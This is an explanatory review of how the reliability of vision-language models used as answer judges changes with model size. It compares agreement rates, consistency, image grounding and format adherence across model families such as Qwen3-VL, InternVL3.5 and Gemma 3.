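# Does judge reliability improve with scale? Small and large vision-language models on the same grading errors

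## How a vision-language model grades answers and what model size means

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about documents. Developers also use them to grade other models' answers on the same tasks, and researchers call a model in that role a judge. A judge's verdicts decide benchmark rankings, and developers also use them to train models, which can then learn the judge's errors. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used an older model with 72 billion parameters as one of the judges that scored answers during the training of its Qwen3-VL family.

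Judges of that size need a lot of hardware, and the strongest commercial ones require users to send their images to an outside company. Many organisations would rather run a small open model themselves, so in *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters as judges of answers about charts. The best agreed with a far stronger judge about 80% of the time and the worst less than 10%. The models are so close in size that parameter count alone can hardly explain this difference.

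### Where multimodal judges came from

Older automatic metrics counted the words that an answer shared with a reference answer. *Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the weakness with a parody of the Mona Lisa that has a dachshund's head. A good description of the picture scored only 0.326 on ROUGE-L, an overlap metric, because it used different words from the reference answer. Text-only language models could grade more flexibly, but they needed a second model to describe the image for them, and mistakes in that model's description carried over into the grade. Prometheus-Vision, which appeared in January 2024, was the first open vision-language model trained specifically to grade, and it gave the description of the parody 5 out of 5.

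A month later, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark that compared multimodal judges with human verdicts, built on 4,414 image-instruction pairs. GPT-4V, the strongest judge tested, agreed with the human annotators in 77.3% of comparisons between two answers, excluding ties. Its numerical scores matched the human scores much less closely, with a correlation of 0.490. Later benchmarks added harder cases, safety questions, video and audio. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reviews this work and argues that it still lacked a critical examination of the judges' reliability.

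### From image to verdict

Most current vision-language models have three parts. In Qwen3-VL, a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, and a small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block into one "visual token". The language model then reads the visual tokens and the text tokens and writes its reply one token at a time. The user turns this general-purpose model into a judge by writing a prompt. Because the language model can produce a fluent verdict from the text alone, the design does not guarantee that the image influences the verdict.

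The prompts in Laskar and colleagues' chart study are typical. They tell the model to act as a human evaluator, name a criterion such as factual correctness or informativeness, and supply the question, the chart and one or two answers. The model must reply with a verdict and an explanation in JSON, a structured text format. A program then extracts the verdict, and any reply it cannot read counts as an error.

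The two main forms of grading are pairwise, in which the judge chooses the better of two answers or sometimes declares a tie, and pointwise, in which it scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 5. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows both with a photograph of a small train in a park and a question asking for the specifics visible in the image. Answer A describes a train with six cars, and answer B describes four red cars. In pairwise grading, the judge prefers B and explains that the photograph shows four cars. In pointwise grading, the judge sees only answer B and gives it 85 points, commenting that the train is standing still rather than travelling and that the answer leaves out a building and a wooden fence.

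Answer A also described the train as travelling. The pairwise explanation omits this mistake, which cannot distinguish the answers because both make it. Pointwise grading can expose shared mistakes, but the judge must apply the scale consistently across answers, which is also difficult. Chen and colleagues found that Google's Gemini scored most answers about 4 out of 5 and rarely gave a 1 or 2.

Each form of grading has its own measure, and both need a reference verdict, a judgment by a human or a strong model that counts as correct. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer as the reference verdict. Error distance is the average absolute gap between the judge's score and the reference score. If the judge gives an answer 4 and the reference score is 2, the error on that answer is 2.

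A reference answer, as distinct from a reference verdict, is a model solution that the judge may see, and grading "with reference" means that the prompt contains one. In the chart study, including a reference answer made little difference, although one would expect it to help because the judge could compare two texts instead of interpreting a chart. LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with GPT-4o on 74.9% of pairs with a reference answer and 75.3% without, and Laskar and colleagues found no statistically significant effect across the judges. The smallest judge, Qwen2-VL-2B, did better without the reference answer, at 55.7% against 47.4%.

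LLaVA-Critic is a critic model, meaning a vision-language model fine-tuned for grading. Xiong and colleagues trained general models of 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 113,000 grading examples to predict both the verdict and its justification. GPT-4o wrote the justifications and all the pointwise scores, while the pairwise preferences came partly from people and partly from GPT-4V. A critic model trained this way learns the grading habits of its label sources as well as their skill, so high agreement with a GPT model partly measures how well it imitates GPT grading.

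### Parameters, dense models and mixtures of experts

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model's name usually gives their total in billions, so an 8B model has about 8 billion. A dense model uses nearly all of them to process each token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a figure of two arithmetic operations per parameter, which comes to about 16 billion operations per token for an 8B model.

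In a mixture-of-experts model, computation does not rise in step with size. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, contain many parallel blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of two models that *Theia* (2026) compares as caption writers, activates 9 of its 256 experts at a time. The "35B" and "A3B" in its name mean 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active. Extra experts add almost no computation, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out, but each one takes up memory.

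A judge called 30B-A3B therefore needs roughly as much computation as a 3B model and as much memory as a 30B model. Neither number reliably indicates its ability. When Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) added experts while holding the active parameters fixed in *Mixture of Parrots*, the models kept getting better at memorising facts, but their reasoning levelled off. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) likewise found that reasoning depends on the computation a model performs per token. Total size mattered more in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which trained simple classifiers to detect truth from the internal states of language models. The two mixture-of-experts models that had dense relatives behaved like dense models somewhat below their total size.

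Grading draws on both knowledge and reasoning, so these results do not settle where a mixture-of-experts judge belongs on a scale of model size, and neither do direct measurements. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports average agreement in grading general image questions in 25 languages. Agreement was 62.2% for the dense Qwen3-VL-8B, 63.4% for the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 68.8% for the dense Qwen3-VL-32B. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale puts the mixture model level with a dense model of about 10 billion parameters. On the study's chart questions, it scored 63.7%, between the 4B model's 62.7% and the 8B model's 64.5%, equivalent to a dense model of about 6 billion parameters. The gaps are small and these equivalents are rough.

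Whether a judge reasons before answering can also change which model scores higher. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) rated judges on overall reliability, with a maximum score of 1. The 30B-A3B model scored below the 8B model when both answered directly (0.678 against 0.738) and above it when both reasoned at length first (0.713 against 0.655). A plot of judge quality against size should therefore not put mixture-of-experts models like the 30B-A3B on the same line as dense models.

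### Size ladders

Ranking all available judges by parameter count is a misleading way to study the effect of size, because the models also differ in training and age. The largest model in the chart study, Idefics-9B, agreed with the reference verdicts on less than 25% of pairs, while XGen-MM, with 3.8 billion parameters, exceeded 70%. This gap doesn't show that extra parameters hurt, because Laskar and colleagues traced the failure of Idefics largely to ignored instructions and malformed output, which have more to do with its training than its size. Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer model, outperforms the previous generation's 72B model on reasoning tasks, so a comparison of the two would show the smaller model ahead for reasons unrelated to size.

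Much of this confusion goes away with a size ladder, which is a set of models from one family and generation that differ mainly in parameter count, such as the dense Qwen3-VL models at 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B. These models share an architecture and a general training recipe, so a steady change from the smallest to the largest is much better evidence about size than any comparison between families.

"Mainly" is a real qualification, however. The vision encoder often changes somewhere along the ladder:

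| Ladder | Models | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B | about 300 million parameters |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B, 32B | about 400 million parameters |
| InternVL3.5 | 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B, 14B | about 300 million parameters |
| InternVL3.5 | 38B | about 5.5 billion parameters |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B | same design and dimensions |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B, 7B | same design and dimensions |

*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the component sizes for the InternVL3.5 models, an open family from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Between 14B and 38B, the language model roughly doubles in size while the vision encoder grows eighteenfold. If the 38B judge made better use of images than the 14B one, that comparison alone would not show which component was responsible. The encoders may differ less in ability than in size, because the developers first trained the small one to imitate the large one,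 as *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) explains. The Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL pairs, whose specifications appear in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), avoid this problem, but each covers only a narrow range of sizes.

Models of different sizes are also trained differently. The Qwen team improved its lightweight models by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". The student first trains on the teacher's answers. It then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. The data for this stage are text only, but the team reports gains on multimodal reasoning too. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the team had each model attempt the training questions 16 times and removed those it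 answered correctly in more than 90% of attempts, so strong and weak models may have trained on different questions.

Distillation probably narrows the gap between small and large models, because it transfers some of the large model's ability to the small ones. Comparing these models would then understate the effect of size alone. This hardly matters to a user choosing among released models, because the distilled model is the one available.

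Results from two model families are not always independent evidence about the effect of size. The dense InternVL3.5 models and Qwen3-VL both build on Qwen3 language models, so a trend that appears in both families may partly reflect that shared origin.

### Three senses of reliability

Whether reliability improves with size also depends on what reliability means. It can mean accuracy, where the judge gives the right verdict. It can also mean consistency, where the verdict stays the same when something irrelevant to quality changes, such as the order of the two answers. A third meaning is grounding, where the verdict depends on what the image shows.

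An invented example shows how much these can differ. Four photographs of fruit bowls each come with the question of how many apples the bowl holds, a short answer and a long answer. Only the count determines which answer is right. In three of the pairs, the short answer has the right count, while the long one has a wrong count but adds true details, such as the colour of the bowl. In the fourth pair, the long answer has both the right count and true details. Three imaginary judges grade every pair twice, once in each order, giving eight verdicts per judge.

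| What the judge does | Agreement | Pairs that flip with the order | If the image is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the shorter answer | 75% | 0 of 4 | Nothing changes |
| Counts the apples correctly in two photographs; otherwise picks the first answer | 75% | 2 of 4 | Four of the eight verdicts lose their basis |
| Picks the answer with more details that the photograph confirms, and ignores the count | 25% | 0 of 4 | All eight verdicts lose their basis |

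The top two judges tie on agreement, so a leaderboard based only on agreement would rank them equally. But the first never uses the photograph, and its agreement would drop to zero on a test set where all the long answers were correct. The judge in the bottom row is consistent and reads the image accurately, but it applies the wrong standard.

Real judges can also be more accurate than others but less consistent. In *Lost in Translation*, Qwen3-VL-4B agreed with the reference verdicts 61.9% of the time on general image questions, but its agreement differed by 36.4 points between the two orders of the answers. For Gemma-3-12B the difference was only 8.1 points, but it agreed with the reference verdicts just 42.0% of the time. Language can also change a verdict. Laskar and colleagues describe a photograph of a dog tied to a bench, where one answer invents an inscription on the bench, "WATSON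 BOWL". Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rejected that answer in English. When given the same pair of answers in French, it preferred the invented one and praised it for identifying the inscription correctly.

Grounding, or how much a judge's scores depend on the image, has to be tested separately from stability. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a black one and measured how far the judge's score fell, as a fraction of the largest possible fall. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.049, so its scores barely changed. The same judge was among the steadier ones under harmless changes, with stability values between 0.88 and 0.97 out of 1, but that is less reassuring given how little removing the image affected its scores.

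In the same study, the larger of two LLaVA-Critic models was more consistent and depended less on the image. When the researchers altered images without changing their meaning, the 72B model had a stability of 0.931, against 0.869 for the 7B model. When they blacked out the image, the 72B model's scores fell by 0.147 of the possible amount and the 7B model's by 0.238.

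## Agreement with the correct verdict, from small models to large

Most studies of judges report agreement first. Much of the evidence on how it changes with model size comes from two studies by a team based mainly at York University in Canada. The 2025 chart study compares small models from many families, and *Lost in Translation*, from 2026, covers full ranges of model sizes.

### The chart study and MM-JudgeBench

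The chart study by Laskar and colleagues used charts from two datasets. OpenCQA has about 1,100 test questions that call for an explanatory answer. VisText has about 1,200 test charts for each of two kinds of caption. L1 captions describe a chart's construction, such as its title and axes, and L2/L3 captions describe its statistics and trends. Two commercial models, Gemini-1.0-Pro and Claude-3-Haiku, had written the answers and captions. GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B (the study's name for the 72B critic model) graded them for factual correctness, informativeness, relevance and overall quality. The researchers then measured how closely the 13 small open judges reproduced these roughly 100,000 judgments.

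In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar and colleagues tested 22 judges on MM-JudgeBench, a benchmark in 25 languages. Fifteen of the judges are open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and seven are commercial models. The general part of the benchmark, M-VL-RewardBench, contains the 1,250 answer pairs from the English benchmark VL-RewardBench. The chart part, M-OpenCQA, uses OpenCQA questions with answers from the same two models as in the chart study. The team also translated the English benchmark Multimodal RewardBench to make a third set, M-MM-RewardBench. They built this set as training data but also tested most of the judges on it. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, named a winner and gave a reason. Its agreement with the correct verdict is averaged over the two orders.

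The reference verdicts come from different sources. People checked all of the verdicts in VL-RewardBench. The verdicts in Multimodal RewardBench come from expert annotators or from questions with known answers. GPT-5 chose the winners in M-OpenCQA.

### Agreement along the size ladders

| Judge | M-VL-RewardBench | M-OpenCQA | M-MM-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.3% | 56.2% | 51.4% |
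| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.9% | 62.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 64.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 67.4% | 65.4% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 50.0% | 55.3% | 46.4% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 53.6% | 57.7% | 51.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 54.8% | 62.7% | 54.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 52.9% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 58.8% | 66.3% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.9% | 57.0% | 48.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.0% | 59.1% | 57.6% |
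| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0% | 57.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | supplied the verdicts | not tested |

Larger models usually agreed with the correct verdict more often. On M-VL-RewardBench, Qwen3-VL gained 14.5 points between 2B and 32B, or about 3.6 points per doubling of parameters. It gained 7.6 points from 2B to 4B, 0.3 from 4B to 8B, and 6.6 over the two doublings from 8B to 32B. InternVL3.5 gained about 2.3 points per doubling, and its 8B model scored below its 4B model.

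Some of this unevenness is probably chance. The set has about 31,000 items, but they are the same 1,250 pairs in different languages. With 1,250 pairs, the standard error of an agreement rate near 60% is about 1.4 points, so a gap of a point or two between neighbouring model sizes is weak evidence of a real difference.

Model family made a bigger difference than size. Qwen3-VL-4B beat Gemma-3-27B by 16.9 points on M-VL-RewardBench with less than a sixth of the parameters. But the ranking of the families changed between test sets. On M-MM-RewardBench, Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen3-VL-8B. On the chart questions, the Gemma models did not improve with size, while InternVL3.5-14B, which had trailed Qwen3-VL-4B on general questions, came within about a point of Qwen3-VL-32B. Only Qwen3-VL improved with each increase in size on all three sets.

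GPT-5 was 12.5 points ahead of the best open judge. GPT-5's size is not public, so this gap is weak evidence of what more parameters would do for an open model. Commercial models are not always better than open ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a cheap variant, agreed with only 40.8% of the verdicts on M-VL-RewardBench, a lower share than any Qwen3-VL model.

In the chart study, the 3.8B XGen-MM came third, averaging 72.6% across the three sets of questions and captions. It was behind LLaVA-Critic-7B (78.6%) and LLaVA-Next-7B (75.4%) but ahead of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Idefics-9B beat only two models, both 3B models that scored zero.

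The ranking also depended on the form of grading. In pointwise grading, XGen-MM fell to sixth, behind five 7B models, with an average error distance of about 1.0 on the five-point scale. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from fifth to second, with an error distance of about 0.7.

Qwen2-VL is the only model family the study tested at two sizes, 2B and 7B, and the larger model agreed with the correct verdict more often in every comparison. Agreement rose from 54.0% to 66.9% on OpenCQA, from 27.2% to 57.6% on L1 captions and from 3.0% to 70.0% on L2/L3 captions. The last jump probably doesn't reflect a huge gain in chart reading, because the 2B model collapsed only in pairwise grading. When it scored the same kind of captions one at a time, its error distance was 0.9, not much worse than the 7B model's 0.7.

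### Why a judge can score below 50%

A judge choosing between two answers at random would agree with the reference verdict about half the time, and several judges did worse. In the chart study, this is partly because the judge could also declare a tie, so a random choice among the three verdicts would be right only a third of the time. Both studies also counted unreadable output as wrong.

Neither reason explains the Gemma scores on M-VL-RewardBench. The benchmark did not allow ties, and Gemma-3-12B followed the required format in 99.84% of its replies but agreed with only 42.0% of the verdicts. A judge can score this low only if it consistently prefers the wrong answer on many pairs.

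*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 answer pairs. Some items show a photograph of a person and ask whether the person is rich or poor. The right answer is "unclear", because nobody can tell from appearance alone. Llama-3.2-11B chose that answer in only 20.9% of cases, tending instead to prefer answers that made a definite guess. The 90B version chose it in 52.0%, which is no better than chance. Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that size has a U-shaped effect, in which weaker models do worse than chance on some tasks and only stronger ones do better.

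In VL-RewardBench there is a second reason, which also affects what the benchmark can show about size.

### How VL-RewardBench chose its pairs

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *VL-RewardBench* to challenge even strong judges. For two of its three tasks, general questions and hallucination (answers that mention things the image does not show), they started from existing collections of answer pairs. Four models of 7 billion parameters judged each pair three times, with the order of the answers randomised. The researchers kept only the pairs that every model got wrong in most of its three judgements. Human checks then cut these from 3,785 to 932. The benchmark's other 318 pairs, which test reasoning in mathematics and academic subjects, did not go through this filter.

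So about three quarters of the benchmark consists of pairs that small models had already failed, which can exaggerate the benefit of size. Suppose a small judge gets 70 out of 100 pairs right, and a large judge gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, a lead of 10 points. If a benchmark keeps only the 30 pairs that the small judge got wrong, the small judge scores 0% and the large one 33%. A small judge not used in the filtering would not score zero, but the more weaknesses it shared with the small models that were used, the worse it would do.

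The original results allow a partial check, and they also extend the comparison to 90 billion parameters, well beyond the largest open model in MM-JudgeBench. Each cell gives the agreement of the smaller model and then of the larger one:

| Models | General (filtered) | Hallucination (filtered) | Reasoning (not filtered) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7B and 72B | 31.6%, 38.1% | 19.1%, 32.8% | 51.1%, 58.0% | 28.3%, 39.5% |
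| Llama-3.2, 11B and 90B | 33.3%, 42.6% | 38.4%, 57.3% | 56.6%, 61.7% | 42.9%, 56.2% |
| Molmo, 7B and 72B | 31.1%, 33.9% | 31.8%, 42.3% | 56.2%, 54.9% | 37.5%, 44.1% |

On the filtered hallucination pairs, the larger models gained between 10.5 and 18.9 points. On the unfiltered reasoning pairs, two of them gained 5 to 7 points and Molmo lost about one. The filter especially skews the Qwen2-VL comparison, because Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models that did the filtering. But the tasks also differ in other ways, since the gains were only 2.8 to 9.3 points on the general pairs, which went through the same filter. The filter probably accounts for part of the gain on hallucination pairs, but these numbers don't measure how much.

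Multimodal RewardBench offers a better test, because Yasunaga and colleagues did not select pairs that small judges had failed. From the smallest model to the largest, Qwen3-VL gained 14.0 points on the translated version of this benchmark, M-MM-RewardBench, and 14.5 on the filtered M-VL-RewardBench. InternVL3.5 and Gemma-3 both gained more on the unfiltered set. These results suggest that the filter is not responsible for most of the benefit of size. The four models used for filtering date from 2023 and 2024, and newer small models may no longer fail on the same pairs.

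The filter still lowers the absolute scores a great deal. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models agreed with more than 95% of the verdicts, compared with 57.6% and 67.2% on the benchmark. A judge with 60% agreement on VL-RewardBench will therefore be right far more often on ordinary pairs.

### What larger judges get right

Multimodal RewardBench also tested the Llama-3.2 models, whose agreement with the correct verdict rose from 52.4% at 11B to 62.4% at 90B. Most of this gain came from short answers. Agreement on visual questions with a one-word or multiple-choice answer rose from 55.8% to 77.1%, and the items about social bias added another three points to the overall gain. Agreement on longer answers and computer code, combined across categories, rose only from about 57% to 60%, so a model eight times the size would have been little better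 for grading detailed descriptions.

The Qwen3-VL models show a similar split between tasks. On M-VL-RewardBench, agreement rose from 55.6% at 2B to 73.4% at 32B on hallucination pairs, and from 58.0% to 68.5% on reasoning pairs. On general questions it rose only from 44.2% to 49.7%, so the 32B model did no better than chance. GPT-5 reached 60.9% on those questions. A plausible explanation is that hallucination and reasoning pairs usually contain a definite mistake that a more capable model can find, while the better answer to an open-ended request also depends on what people value in an answer. Llama's small gain on pairs decided by human preference alone, from 65.8% to 68.4%, fits this explanation.

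Larger judges are not always more consistent across languages. Kazakh, the only low-resource language of the 25, was the hardest for most judges. On M-VL-RewardBench, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 5.0 points lower in Kazakh than in English, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 7.6 points lower. The gap also widened on the chart questions, from 1.8 to 6.2 points. On M-MM-RewardBench it was 7.5 points at 2B, 12.7 at 4B and 4.7 at 32B. The gaps at 2B are small partly because that model is close to guessing even in English, so its accuracy can't fall much further. Even so, the 32B model scored 62.0% in Kazakh, about the same as the 4B model in English. GPT-5 scored only 1.1 points lower in Kazakh than in English.

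Poor translation can lower a judge's score as much as switching to a smaller model. When Laskar and colleagues replaced Gemini-3-Pro with the weakest of their translators, Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8% to 58.1%, below the 8B model's score on the better translations. The ranking of the Qwen3-VL models stayed the same.

### Newer tests of open judges

In most tests from the second half of 2026, larger judges did better, though there were some big exceptions. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 judges whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer or phone. The judges saw the agent's written steps and its last few screenshots, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts for 1,019 runs. Of two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-VL-30B was right on 69.4% of the runs and Qwen3-VL-235B on 74.0%.

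Both models accepted nearly every successful run but recognised only 46.3% and 54.9% of the failed ones. Sun and colleagues also tested them on a harder subset, drawn mostly from runs on which human annotators had disagreed. In this subset 70% of the runs had failed, and both models scored about 31% because they called almost every run a success. Selecting hard cases removed the larger model's advantage here, whereas the VL-RewardBench filter tends to increase it. The team's own open judges, trained for this task, scored 60.2% on the hard subset with 9 billion parameters and 62.7% with 35 billion.

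A tendency to accept too much would also explain a result in *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark of how well models learn from images and text in their prompts. Three Qwen3-VL judges graded the same answers from two models. The 4B judge gave an average score of 0.212, the 8B judge 0.171 and the 32B judge 0.156. All three ranked the same model first, so a developer who only compares models might not notice the difference, but a reported score would be about a third higher with the smallest judge than with the largest. The comparison had no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was most accurate.

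Doubling the size had a clearer benefit in *When the Judge Acts* (2026), where the judge had to pick the best of several images for each of 300 prompts about particular cultures. Qwen3-VL-4B's picks scored 0.044 higher on quality than random picks, and Qwen3-VL-8B's scored 0.097 higher. The 4B model did worse than CLIP, an older and much simpler model for matching images with text, which gained 0.069. The two Qwen3-VL models were almost level on M-VL-RewardBench, so doubling the size can help much more on some tasks than on others.

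An earlier study, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (February 2026), found no benefit from size when judges graded generated images. It estimated how much of the variation in a judge's scores reflects real differences between the items rather than noise. On text tasks, a 235B Qwen3 model was more reliable by this measure than a 30B one, but on VIEScore, the image benchmark, both scored between 0.90 and 0.95 out of 1. This measures consistency, not accuracy.

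Small models may also hold more relevant information than appears in their written verdicts. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple linear formula that turns a model's internal activations into a score for an answer. They trained it on real captions paired with copies that a program had altered, for instance by replacing a colour. On the English VL-RewardBench, a probe on Qwen3-VL-2B agreed with 66.9% of the correct verdicts and one on Qwen3-VL-32B with 72.4%. When Laskar and colleagues asked the same two models for written verdicts on the English pairs, agreement was 55.5% and 69.6%.

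The gap between the sizes is 5.5 points with the probe and 14.1 without it. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of a small judge's disadvantage arises when it turns its internal information into a verdict. The probe's benefit depends on the task. The 2B probe did well on hallucination pairs (76.2%), where the hallucinated answers resemble the altered captions, but poorly on general questions (42.5%).

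### Agreement with a stronger model

In the chart study and on M-OpenCQA, the reference verdicts come from other models, which also make mistakes. Suppose the reference model picks the better answer in a share *r* of the pairs, the judge does so in a share *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*). If *r* is 80%, a judge that is right 60% of the time will show 56% agreement and one that is right 80% of the time will show 68%, so a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 12. A perfect judge would show only 80% agreement, and a judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the reference model would show 100%.

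Under these assumptions, a model's verdicts, used as the reference, can still rank judges correctly, but they understate the benefit of size. In practice, models often make the same errors, which can also change the ranking. On the L2/L3 chart captions, LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with 85.1% of the verdicts of the larger LLaVA-Critic-70B and with 69.0% of GPT-4o's. It was the best judge in the study when LLaVA-Critic-70B was the reference, but slightly behind two other 7B models when GPT-4o was. Shared training is not the whole explanation, because LLaVA-Next-7B, which had no critic training, showed a similar gap. On the L1 captions, LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed more with GPT-4o than with LLaVA-Critic-70B.

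The same judge's results show that an agreement figure means little without its test conditions. The judge's agreement with GPT-4o on OpenCQA was 75.3% without a reference answer, but its agreement with GPT-5 on the English part of M-OpenCQA was only 56.0%. The newer study also changed the prompt, removed the option of a tie and averaged over both orders of each pair, so the change of reference model is only one possible cause of the lower figure. Human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-5 on a sample of these pairs, which makes its verdicts a reasonable standard, but neither figure is the share of charts on which the judge is right.

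Even when the reference verdicts are correct, a judge's agreement with them may not predict how useful it will be. A common use is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the judge picks one. Li and colleagues tested six judges this way on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, and found correlations above 0.9 between a judge's VL-RewardBench score and the improvement the judge produced. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy of one 7B model rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relationship among their probes. On a set of difficult questions, the 2B probe beat the 8B probe by 3.6 points at choosing answers, although the 8B probe scored 1.3 points higher on VL-RewardBench. The findings are compatible because that difference in VL-RewardBench scores is small, and agreement is probably a good guide to which judge will select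 better answers only when the difference is large.

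## Format errors

A format error is a reply from which a program cannot extract a verdict in the required form. The judge may leave out a quotation mark, write a paragraph instead of JSON, or describe the chart without grading anything. A wrong judgment is a verdict that the program can read but that disagrees with the reference. Format adherence is the share of a judge's replies that the program can read.

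Agreement figures combine format errors with wrong judgments, so some of the small models' disadvantage may come from bad formatting rather than bad grading. A better parser can sometimes recover the judgment from a badly formatted reply, but correcting a wrong judgment requires a better judge.

### Separating format from judgment

In the chart study, Laskar and colleagues counted unreadable replies as wrong in pairwise grading and gave them an error distance of 5 in pointwise grading. An unreadable reply is therefore penalized more than any readable score, which can be off by at most 4 on the five-point scale.

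The pairwise rule makes agreement the product of two quantities:

agreement = share of replies that are readable × agreement among the readable replies

Dividing agreement by format adherence estimates how well a judge grades when it produces a usable verdict. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports the necessary figures for OpenCQA, using prompts that each name a single criterion.

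| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all replies | 49.54% | 66.74% | 17.2 |
| Format adherence | 81.10% | 97.78% | 16.7 |
| Agreement among readable replies (estimate) | 61.1% | 68.3% | 7.2 |

By this estimate, more than half of the larger model's lead came from better formatting.

The result is approximate because the adherence figures average over pairwise and pointwise prompts, while the agreement figures cover only pairwise ones. At least one judge, Phi-3.5-Vision (3.8 billion parameters), failed more often on pairwise prompts. Its overall adherence was 79.99%, but if 20% of its pointwise replies had been unreadable, the penalty alone would have given it an error distance of 1.00, and its actual error distance was 0.82. If Qwen2-VL-2B also failed more often on pairwise prompts, dividing its agreement by 81.10% corrects too little. With a pairwise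 adherence of 73%, for example, its agreement among readable replies would be about 68%, level with the 7B model.

The estimate could also overstate the small model's accuracy. The division is valid only if the unreadable replies would have been right as often as the readable ones. If a judge breaks the required format mainly on difficult charts, its readable replies are mostly on easier ones.

### Format adherence and model size

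In the chart study, format adherence across all tests averaged 78.9% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 98.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B. All seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters exceeded 90%. But XGen-MM reached 97.6% with 3.8 billion parameters, while Phi-3.5-Vision, which is the same size, reached 83.3%. Idefics-9B, the largest model, averaged only 35.0%, and PaliGemma-3B and ChartGemma-3B scored zero.

The zeros come from models that did not attempt the task. When asked to rate a caption about car registrations, PaliGemma kept repeating a description of the chart's subject. Laskar and colleagues point out that PaliGemma has no instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a prompt asks. ChartGemma, a version of PaliGemma specialised for charts, was asked to choose between two short Python programs and replied with two print statements, one for each model's name. The original question had asked for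 Python code only, so ChartGemma may have followed that instruction instead of the one to judge the programs.

Idefics-9B's agreement averaged about 22% over the three sets of chart questions and captions. Dividing by 35.0% to exclude format errors raises this to roughly 60%, though such a large correction makes the estimate rough. Qwen2-VL-7B is not far above that, at 66% by the same calculation.

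Training can change a model's format adherence without changing its size. When Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on chart judgments, its format adherence rose from 0% to 77.0%, and its pairwise agreement on VisText rose from 0% to 55.9%.

The newer models in *Lost in Translation* show a clearer pattern by size. On M-VL-RewardBench, Laskar and colleagues found format adherence above 95% for almost all open models with more than 2 billion parameters, and below 90% for smaller ones. Most commercial models reached 100%. All the prompts in this test are pairwise, so the averaging problem in the chart study does not affect this difference by size.

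Formatting can explain only part of the difference between Qwen3-VL-4B and the 32B model. Even if only 95% of the 4B model's replies followed the required format, its agreement among readable replies would be 65.2% instead of 61.9%, still below the 32B model's uncorrected 68.8%. Formatting may matter more for the smallest models. If 90% of Qwen3-VL-2B's replies followed the format, its agreement among readable replies would be 60.3% instead of 54.3%, which would close much of its gap with the 4B model.

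The main exception was LLaVA-Critic-7B, with an adherence of 69.3%. Its agreement was 49.5%, which Laskar and colleagues took as a sign that its critic training generalises poorly. Dividing agreement by adherence gives about 71%, similar to Qwen3-VL-32B. LLaVA-Critic-7B may therefore have been one of the better open judges when it wrote a readable verdict, although the pairs it failed on may have been harder. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had a grading problem instead, with only 40.8% agreement despite an adherence of about 98%, so formatting explains almost none of its disagreement.

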